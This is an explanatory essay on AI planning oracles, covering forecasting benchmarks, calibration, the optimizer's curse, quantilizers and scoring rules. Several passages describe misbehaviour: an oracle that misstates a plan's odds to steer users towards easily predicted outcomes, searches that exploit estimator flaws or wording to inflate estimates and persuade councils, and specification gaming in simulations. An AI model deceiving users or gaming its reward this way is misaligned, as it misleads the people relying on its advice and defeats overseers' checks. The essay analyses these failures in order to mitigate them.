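*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), an enlarged study under the same title, tested 24 models in three simulators. The researchers paused each simulated world, gave the models a written report on its state, and asked about the future. They then ran it forward about 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city had a fire in 30 of the 1,000 runs, the true probability was about 3%. The researchers could then score a forecast against that probability instead of a single outcome, which might have been a fluke.

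The questions closest to a planning oracle's work concerned vaccination. Each of the four simulated worlds was a region of 5,000 people with an epidemic under way. The models were given the disease's characteristics and the number of infections up to day 20, then predicted how many more people would catch it by day 40 and by day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The models gave each prediction as five percentiles, from the 10th (a value the outcome should fall below 10% of the time) to the 90th.

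A forecaster can get a long way on these questions with a standard set of equations called SIR, which track how many people are susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*) in a population of *N*:

new infections per day = β × *S* × *I* / *N*

recoveries per day = γ × *I*

Here β is the number of contacts a person has each day times the chance that a contact passes on the disease, and γ is one divided by the length of an infection in days. In one of the worlds, people had about 6 contacts a day, each contact had a 4% chance of passing on the disease, and infections lasted 10 days on average. Each case would infect 6 × 0.04 × 10 = 2.4 others if everyone were susceptible. By day 20, 1,129 people had caught the disease, leaving 77% susceptible, so a new case would infect about 1.9 others. Vaccinating a quarter of the population lowers this to about 1.4, so the epidemic keeps growing.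 Vaccinating half brings it just below 1, and vaccinating 90% brings it to about 0.3, which ends the epidemic quickly.

All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine. Accuracy was generally higher for more capable models, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. The average error at 25% vaccination coverage was about three times the error at 90%, probably because it is easy to predict few infections when the vaccine nearly stops the disease. Errors measured in number of people were larger at day 60 than at day 40 for 19 of the 23 models.

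Lee and colleagues compared the models with the SIR equations only on the questions without vaccination, where just 7 of the 24 models outperformed the equations. The equations used only information in the written report, so most of the models had enough information to make a better forecast than they did. An oracle that could run a short program might have solved the equations.

Even these scores don't isolate the effect of the vaccine. Suppose 1,000 people would catch the disease without it and 500 with it. A model that predicts 1,500 and 500 would be exactly right about infections with the vaccine, but its estimate of infections prevented would be 1,000, twice the true number. Similarly, a council that wants to know how much damage a levee avoids needs the forecasts with and without the levee to both be right, or at least wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

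All the models' forecasts for rare events were too high on average. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, a free version of the game SimCity, and asked the models to forecast 940 events with true probabilities of 5% or less. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better than a constant forecast of 5%. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events whose true probability averaged 2%.

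The choice of questions accounts for some of this. When the true probability is 1%, a forecaster can overestimate by much more than it can underestimate, and the fixed answer of 5% relies on the knowledge that every event in the set is rare. Still, 16 models in Micropolis and 9 in FreeCiv beat a base rate that didn't use that knowledge, so the others could have improved by giving that base rate as their answer. More capable models overestimated less in Micropolis. For the town, errors of this size could hide the main advantage of buyouts, since a plan with a 1% chance of failure looks no safer than one with a 5% chance if the oracle reports 10% for both.

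The models also gave ranges that missed too many outcomes. In FreeCiv, the interval from a model's 5th to its 95th percentile should contain 90% of outcomes, but it contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. These figures don't show how much of the error came from ranges that were too narrow and how much from ranges centred in the wrong place. The upper end was often too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time on average, instead of the expected 25%.

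Models made the same error on real data. Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states for seasons starting between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the true number exceeded their 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. Both measles epidemics and FreeCiv's civilizations can grow very quickly, so the error may be specific to quantities that grow this way. Many plans depend on quantities like these, including the number of houses that developers build behind a levee.

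To test how models use new information, Lee and colleagues had them make a forecast in FreeCiv, revealed one fact, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked for the forecast again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved it by the wrong amount so often that, across all the questions, the new forecasts were on average no better than the old ones. The revealed facts were observations rather than actions somebody took, so the experiment tests P(Y | X). An oracle with the same weakness could correctly tell a council that a new housing estate makes the levee more valuable but get the new value badly wrong.

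In all these results, the test setup probably made the models look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues set each model to its lowest reasoning level where they could, and often put up to 50 questions in one prompt. In a small check on 200 FreeCiv questions, they raised the reasoning level of seven models by one step. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The grouping of the questions also changed, so the check doesn't show exactly what effect the extra reasoning had.

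### Published policy evaluations

Economists have estimated the effects of many real policies using experiments and careful comparisons. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) used 40 of these findings to test GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One finding was that more parents collect their children late from daycare when they are fined for it. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were right.

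That average combines two different tests. On 14 yes-or-no questions, the models were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer to at least 13 of these was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored at least 93%. On the other 26 questions, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they were right 69.3% of the time. None of the questions asked how large the effect was.

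Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 80.8% to 95.5%. Telling them to act as an experienced econometrician lowered it to 68.6%, and most of the resulting errors on the harder questions were answers of "no significant change". Accuracy dropped to 57.1% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A user who mentions a false belief while asking for a plan could presumably reduce accuracy in a similar way.

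The larger problem is that he deliberately chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so a model could give the right answer by recalling the study instead of predicting the result. He argues that recall can't explain the results, because models did no better on studies with more citations and were right only 39% of the time about the widely cited study of daycare fines. This is fairly weak evidence, since all 40 findings were well known and the number of citations may hardly affect recall above a certain level of fame. The 79.6% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how well these models would do on a policy nobody has tried.

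*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five changes to the rules for user-written corrections on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Models had some success predicting whether activity would rise or fall, but simulations guided by models matched the daily figures poorly. Other things were changing on the network at the same time, so even the correct answers don't establish what the new rules caused.

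### Experiments nobody has run yet

A better way to rule out memory is to ask about experiments before anyone runs them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Half the prompts asked for a change that would improve the program's score, and half for a plausible one that would worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code, the idea and the exact edit. After losing 19 ideas to failed runs and unusable predictions, the researchers compared the rest with what happened:

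| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

An R² of 1 means that predicted and actual changes lie on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The best model reached only about 0.5, although under simple assumptions this is enough for its top-ranked idea to achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain on average. Accuracy also varied between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so a good record on one kind of plan may not carry over to a similar kind.

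The slope is the average change in the prediction for each unit of actual change. Because every slope is below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. It would be a mistake to correct for this by scaling every prediction up. A user starts from the prediction and wants to know the likely result, which requires the slope of the line in the other direction. For a straight-line fit, that is R² divided by the reported slope:

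0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 10 units, the actual change would have been about 8 on average. For Kimi K3, it would have been about 6. Large predictions exceed the results because they include some of the model's errors. Large actual changes also exceed their predictions, because they include effects the model failed to foresee. An oracle's designers could use past results to estimate how much to scale down its predictions, and do so before showing them to anyone.

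More reasoning improved the forecasts of the three strongest models. Going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. Hong found that models preferred their own work when judging it, but in these forecasts the models showed no sign of being more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models.

The models in this test had no records of similar experiments. Such records helped a lot in the study by Wang and colleagues, where better predictions also led to better choices. When a model had to pick three of sixteen proposed experiments, it lost some of the possible gain if it missed the best one. Records from the same setting reduced that loss by 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

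Machine learning experiments may be easier than most for models to predict, since models have read a great deal of code and the experiments run entirely on computers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results. The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. These figures can't be compared with a single score for guessing, because some questions were multiple choice and others asked for a number or a written explanation.

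The models and the experts differed much more in how well they could tell which predictions to trust. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on outcomes they considered highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how they rated their confidence or the outcome's predictability. A laboratory could save money by acting only on the experts' surest predictions, but it could not use the models' ratings this way.

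Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others in the study. The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest that current models can predict the outcomes of some experiments reasonably well, but those results come from another field and don't include the models' stated confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models are any better at recognising which outcomes in a chemistry laboratory they can predict.

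Background notes that experts had prepared for each experiment raised the models' accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. Notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered accuracy by introducing irrelevant details or false assumptions. An oracle that does its own research before estimating a plan's consequences could have the same problem.

### Cost and duration

Users of a planning oracle will often want to know what a plan will cost and how long it will take. Much of the recent work on models covers only how long the model's own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that their estimates were four to seven times too high. The models predicted that work they finished in seconds would take minutes, as it might for a person. On tasks with several steps, their estimates were off by a factor of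 five to ten.

Newer models make errors in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a test built from 222 tasks, including programming and research, and found that Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long they would take. Keeping to a schedule is a separate skill. When asked to work for a set time, Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.9 for Fable 5.1. But in 14 of 158 runs, Astra seemed to finish and then waited for the time to pass.

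People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on financial work, a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours each on average. The analysts who did them took more than 18, partly because the professional had assumed a familiar way of working and the test required extra steps. If a model bases its estimates on what people write about their plans, it could overestimate how long its own work will take and underestimate how long a builder will need.

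Language models seem to have some ability to estimate how much effort human work requires. Software teams often rate tasks in "story points", which measure relative effort rather than hours. In *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026), models with no special training rated tasks from 16 projects using only their titles and descriptions, and these ratings correlated moderately with the real ones. Such ratings could help a team decide which task is bigger, but not predict when the software will be ready.

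*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) states that early estimates for large industrial and nuclear projects predict the final cost poorly, and that overruns grow as design and construction proceed. It recommends correcting these estimates with reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate using the overruns of similar past projects.

Suppose ten comparable levees had final costs of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5 times their early estimates. Five of them cost no more than 1.2 times the estimate, and eight cost no more than 1.5 times. If the engineers estimate 12 million for the new levee, the town has about a 50% chance of building it for 14.4 million or less, and about an 80% chance of building it for 18 million or less. An oracle should report both figures, because a council that budgets for the lower one will run out of money about half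 the time.

A new kind of project may have no suitable group of past projects to compare it with. Nobody has built a fleet of fusion power plants, for example, so planners compare them with a mixture of fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. A language model could help find such comparisons, but none of these studies tests whether doing so would help it predict the cost of a levee better than the engineers do.

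### What a stated probability is worth

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and count how often the events happen. Imagine that an oracle has made 100 forecasts about whether building projects will finish late:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Projects that finished late | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Each group is off by 10 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 10 points. The oracle's Brier score is 0.21, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 divides it into three parts:

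0.21 = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24.

The 0.01 is the penalty for poor calibration, the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often projects given that probability finish late. The 0.04 is a credit for separating the projects into groups with different risks. The 0.24 depends only on the overall share of projects that finish late, here 40%, and is the score the oracle would get by answering 40% every time.

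To remove the penalty, the designers recalibrate future forecasts by replacing every stated 10% with 20% and every 70% with 60%. If the pattern holds, the expected score improves from 0.21 to 0.20. The credit stays the same because the oracle still sorts the projects into the same two groups.

This correction would change every confidence stated by the models in *SciPredict* to about 20%. The confidences would then be calibrated, but the laboratory still couldn't use them to tell good predictions from bad ones. The same correction would turn the experts' ratings into probabilities ranging from about 5% to about 80%, which are far more useful for deciding which experiments to run.

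The correction also has to be learned from forecasts of the same kind. In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts were too high for rare events and too low on average for events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. In Micropolis, some models' forecasts in that range were too high and others' were too low. A correction learned from one simulator could therefore worsen forecasts in the other.

When failures are rare, there may be too few of them to check an oracle's estimates. If an oracle gives each of 100 levees a 1% chance of failing, we should expect one failure if it is right and two if the true risk is twice as high. We couldn't tell which is true from a single set of results. If the levees are supposed to last thirty years, we would also have to wait a long time for those results.

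An oracle can also decline to give an estimate. Whether it should depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "I don't know" scores zero. With a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the oracle should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold rises to 75%. The experts in *SciPredict* could follow this last rule and still answer the questions they considered most predictable. The models should have declined nearly every question, because their accuracy was not much above 20% at any confidence rating.

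Averaging several forecasts can help even when nobody knows which is best. Suppose three forecasters give a project a 10%, 30% and 80% chance of finishing late, and it does finish late. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average about 0.45. The average forecast is 40%, with a squared error of 0.36. The squared error of the average forecast always equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is never worse than their average error, though it can easily be worse than the best forecaster's.

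In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond the top ten lowered the team's score. The gap between small and large teams was wider in summer, when the ten best bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that every forecast shares, so a council that asks one oracle about its levee ten times will mainly learn how consistent the oracle is. When He took the majority of each model's ten answers to the same question, overall accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models mostly gave the same wrong answer each time.

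## Why the top-ranked plan tends to disappoint

An oracle's estimates can be right on average and still mislead a council that uses them to rank plans. Suppose three flood plans would each bring the town a net benefit of zero, and the oracle's estimate of each is off by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the three estimates is probably too high, so a council that picks the plan with that estimate will probably get less benefit than it expected.

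Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three plans are worthless and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 million, the highest estimate averages 8.5 million. With ten worthless plans, it averages 15.4 million. With thirty, it averages about 20 million, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

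### Why unbiased estimates don't prevent it

Write μ for a plan's true net benefit and *V* for the oracle's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased if, whatever the true values are, each *V* averages out to its own μ. Let *t* be the plan the oracle ranks top and *b* the plan that is really best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a one-line proof:

*V*ₜ − μₜ ≥ *V*ₜ − μ_b ≥ *V*_b − μ_b.

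The left-hand inequality holds because the best plan is worth at least as much as the top-ranked one. The right-hand inequality holds because the top-ranked plan has the highest estimate. The far-right quantity is the error for one fixed plan. That error averages zero, so the error for the top-ranked plan must average at least zero, and it averages more than zero if the errors ever change which plan comes first.

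Real differences between the plans weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler considered three plans whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The decision-maker picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that the disappointment is larger than they first reported and shrinks more slowly as the plans move apart. With gaps twice as wide, the decision-maker picks the best plan 92% of the time, but the average overestimate is still 0.21 standard deviations.

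Errors do less harm when all the plans share them. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 million too high or 10 million too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the council will then choose a plan whose estimate is too high. The chosen estimate is therefore 5 million too high on average. If both errors come from the same river forecast, the estimates will be too high or too low together, and the chosen estimate's average error is zero.

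That protection covers only the choice between the two plans. The council can also do nothing, which has no forecast error, and it will build only if a plan looks better than that. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an example of how this kind of selection can produce a large error even with a single plan. Adapted to the town, the example is a plan that would leave it 10 million worse off, with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 10 million. About 84% of the time, the estimate is below zero and the council rejects the plan. In the other 16%, the estimate averages a gain of about 5 million, which is 15 million too high.

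### Twenty plans or a thousand

An oracle can consider far more plans than a human planning office, and this makes the curse worse. Suppose the true net benefits of the candidate plans average zero with a standard deviation of 10 million, and the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The estimates then vary more than the true values do, with a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 million.

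The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 26.4 million. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of that height is real benefit and half is error. The council reads 26.4 million and gets 13.2 million. For 1,000 candidates the multiple is 3.24:

| Candidate plans | Average top estimate | Average true benefit | Overstatement |
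|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

The wider search is worthwhile because it raises the real benefit from 13.2 to 22.9 million. But a council that budgets on the estimate will be short by 22.9 million instead of 13.2 million. It will also usually miss the best of the 1,000 plans, which is worth 32.4 million on average, because errors in the estimates usually rank another plan first.

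### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known about plans of that kind beforehand. If plans like this one have an average true value of *m* with standard deviation *s*, and the estimate's error has standard deviation *e*, the corrected estimate for normal distributions is

*m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (*V* − *m*).

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor. It is close to 1 when the errors in the estimates are small compared with the real differences between plans, and close to 0 when the estimates are mostly noise. In the example it is 100/200, so the correction reduces 26.4 million to 13.2 million and 45.8 million to 22.9 million. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. A wider search produces higher top estimates, but if *m*, *s* and *e* are right, an estimate of a given size needs the same correction whether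 the oracle considered twenty plans or a thousand.

When every estimate has the same shrinkage factor and the same *m*, the ranking stays as it was and only the size of the expected benefit changes. The choice itself can change when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose flood schemes in the region have brought an average net benefit of 6 million, with a standard deviation of 6 million. The oracle estimates 18 million for the levee, with an error of about 6 million because engineers understand levees well. It estimates 22 million for paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood, with an error of about 12 million because hardly anyone has tried it:

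Levee: 6 + [36 / (36 + 36)] × (18 − 6) = 12 million

Fields: 6 + [36 / (36 + 144)] × (22 − 6) = 9.2 million

The levee now ranks first. The council may still want to pay for a better study of the fields, since new information could change a lot when a plan's estimate is uncertain.

The difficulty is knowing *m*, *s* and *e*. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy by asking, of the probability distributions it needs, "where do you get these pdf's?" For levees, an oracle could compare old forecasts with what happened, but a new kind of plan may have no such record, and the oracle would then have to guess how much to distrust its own estimate. A prior that is too pessimistic would also rank good but unusual plans too low. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that the corrected numbers are just more estimates. That is true, but roughly discounted estimates will usually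 be more accurate than undiscounted ones.

Hu and Tang tested the correction by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 separate questions to find out how good they really were. In runs that used only 16 questions for choosing, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points.

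They also estimated the shrinkage factor from the spread of scores that a loop had already produced. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead over the other versions in their round was 5 points too large on average, and after shrinkage it was within 0.6 points of the truth. The estimate from any single run was much less precise. The normal formula also tended to shrink the scores too little, because a few catastrophic rewrites increased *s* and made differences among the leading candidates look more reliable than they were.

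Better estimates didn't lead to better choices over whole runs. None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried for accepting a rewrite outperformed keeping whichever version scored best. Scoring the original and final versions on 64 questions that had played no part in the selection gave an estimate of the total gain that was accurate on average, although a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. A town could similarly have the winning plan's effects estimated again from data that the oracle didn't use to pick it.

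### How much to discount current models

The predictions that Bansal and colleagues collected for machine-learning experiments give a rough idea of the discount that current models need. Dividing R² by the published slope, as in the earlier calculation for Opus 5.5, gives the average actual change for each unit a model predicts. Bansal and colleagues don't report these ratios themselves, but they follow from the published figures:

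| Model | R² ÷ slope | Average actual change when the model predicts +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.62 | 6.2 |

These ratios work the same way as the shrinkage factor. Bansal and colleagues found that the fitted lines pass close to zero, so a prediction can be discounted roughly by multiplying it by the ratio. The ratio doesn't measure skill. GLM-5.3 needs about the same discount as Fable 5.1, although its R² is less than half as high, because its predictions are less extreme. Each experiment ran only once, so chance affected the outcomes, but that lowers R² and the published slope by the same proportion and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged.

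A planning oracle would probably need a larger discount than the table suggests. Half of the prompts asked for ideas that would make the score worse, which spreads the true changes more widely than a search for improvements would. If *s* falls from 10 to 5 while *e* stays at 10, the shrinkage factor drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

The average to shrink estimates towards also depends on which system proposes the plans and how far the search has gone. When Bansal and colleagues asked models for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, compared with 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. An oracle that has already found the obvious improvements to a flood plan should start by assuming that its next idea will make the plan worse.

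### Errors that a search exploits

The explanation so far covers only random errors unrelated to a plan's content. Some errors do depend on the content, and a search over plans can select for them.

Suppose a simulation compares the height of the river with the height of a flood wall, but has no rule for a wall giving way under pressure. Its predictions have been very accurate so far, because every wall that engineers have built was thick enough to hold. A search for the plan with the greatest net benefit returns a wall that is very tall but only a few centimetres thick, since thinness saves money and has no downside in the simulation. Running the simulation again gives the same answer. Halving every estimate still leaves the thin wall in first place with a substantial benefit, even though building it might drown people who thought they were safe.

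Searches in simulated worlds have produced many results of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites programs that were evolved to walk quickly but instead grew long legs and fell over, and simulated swimmers that drew free energy from errors in the software's collision handling.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) places both kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The optimizer's curse is "regressional" Goodhart, and a correct prior removes it. The thin wall is an example of "extremal" Goodhart, where strong optimization leads outside the range in which the estimate tracked the truth. This kind is harder to anticipate because a weak search may show no sign of trouble. A prior that gave enough weight to collapsing walls would solve this too, but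 the search picked the plan because it looks good under the oracle's actual prior.

Accuracy in ordinary tests offers little reassurance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate the problem with software that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial records that resembled the real ones, except that no way of assigning people could do better than chance. Under the standard evaluation method, the software still appeared to raise employment by around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, based on the same type of method, ranged from 22% to 75%.

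The method trains a model to predict each refugee's chance of employment in each city, searches for the assignment with the best predictions, and then uses predictions to calculate the gain. Modern prediction models pull their estimates towards typical values where data are sparse. The resulting errors are small across the placements officials actually made, so the model passes tests of accuracy and calibration. The search, however, selects placements where the model overestimates the chance of employment. Training a separate model on fresh data to evaluate the assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the new model can have the same systematic errors. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in a leading management journal, 53 relied on evaluations of this type.

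The real programmes may still have achieved something. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original research groups established gains without relying on predicted outcomes. Such methods use only past cases where a random decision matched what the new software would have chosen, and weight them to represent everyone. A flood council can rarely do this, because towns don't choose their levees at random and few have tried any particular plan.

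When a language model supplies the estimates, a plan's wording alone may be enough to exploit it. One study found that mentioning an invented consensus among analysts made models much less accurate about real policies. If a system searched over thousands of ways to describe the same proposed levee, it could find phrases that raise the estimate without changing the levee's effect on the river. It could also find phrases that persuade the council considering the plan.

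### Quantilizers

An oracle that optimizes less strongly may be less likely to choose a plan with a flaw that its estimates miss. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised a precise way to limit optimization, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of plans that people trust, such as those competent engineers would propose. It ranks them by estimated benefit and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer over their plans.

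The guarantee holds because the quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become. If the engineers would propose a plan with probability *D*, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most *D*/*q*. So if the base distribution has an expected hidden harm of *c*, the quantilizer's is at most *c*/*q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most 100 times as large.

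Consider the pool of 1,000 plans again, and suppose one of them is a thin wall that would do 1,000 million of damage the estimator can't detect. The table shows what each rule delivers if the errors are only random, and the expected damage if the thin wall has the highest estimate of all, with both figures in millions:

| Rule | Average benefit with random errors | Expected damage in the worst case |
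|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 1 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 12.4 | 10 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 18.8 | 100 |
| Highest estimate | 22.9 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, choosing from the top 10% still comes out ahead in the worst case, unlike choosing from the top 1%, but it gives up almost half the benefit of maximizing. The council would need to know the damage and its probability to predict this, and the estimator fails to detect both. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

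The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the natural candidate, a language model prompted to write the plan that a good and capable person would write. The model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good, and asking for greater ability or selecting more strictly moves further from the plans people have reason to trust. Finding a plan in the top 1% also takes about 100 samples, which is a lot of computation for a modest gain. A commenter replied that being riskier than the model they sample from is no objection to quantilizers, because they are meant to be safer than maximizers. The same arithmetic applies to an oracle that samples 20 plans from a trusted source and reports the best, since any given plan is at most 20 times as likely to be reported as to be drawn in a single sample.

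Carey identified a less obvious gap in the guarantee, which works if the estimates leave out only harms but can fail if they also leave out large benefits. If half the engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of 100 million and the other half a hidden cost of 100 million, the average hidden harm is zero. The formula *c*/*q* then also gives zero, so the quantilizer appears harmless. But the top half of the ranking might consist entirely of the costly plans.

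Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, giving each system a flawed measure of success and recordings of people playing. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than a system trained to maximize the flawed measure. They clearly beat plain imitation of the players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied in only one game, which was one of the two where imitation did better.

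Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer can make each one 10 times as likely, and the whole sequence 1,000 times as likely. The user can also weaken the protection by choosing among several sampled plans. If an oracle draws five plans from the top 10% and the council takes the one with the highest estimate, the limit on expected harm rises from 10 to 50 times the expected harm under the base distribution.

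## How to reward honest recommendations

An oracle can also give misleading estimates because its reward favors them. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score no longer guarantee honest estimates once those estimates influence which plan the user picks, because the user can then score only the estimates for that plan. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can raise its score by steering the user towards a plan whose outcome is easy to predict.

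### Why rewarding accuracy corrupts advice

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 while studying how to elicit forecasts from experts. Hudson (2025) retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and Plan B has a 25% chance, and the user takes whichever plan the oracle rates more likely to succeed. The oracle's reward is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

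If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the user picks Plan A, and the oracle can expect

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

Suppose the oracle instead gives Plan A a 20% chance and still gives Plan B its true 25%. The user now picks Plan B, and the oracle can expect

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The oracle does better by lying, but the user's chance of success falls by half. Checking its forecasts against results would not reveal the lie, even over a thousand such decisions. The oracle would look perfectly calibrated because Plan B succeeds a quarter of the time, as the oracle said, and nobody tries Plan A.

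The Brier score has the same weakness. If an oracle believes a plan will succeed with probability *p* and reports *q*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². An oracle that influences the choice of plan influences *p* as well as *q*. The first term is largest for a plan with a 50% chance of success and smallest for a plan that is almost certain to succeed or fail.

In Hudson's medical example, some intensive care patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor that optimizes only for accuracy does best by reporting 90% without extra care and an even higher chance with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16.

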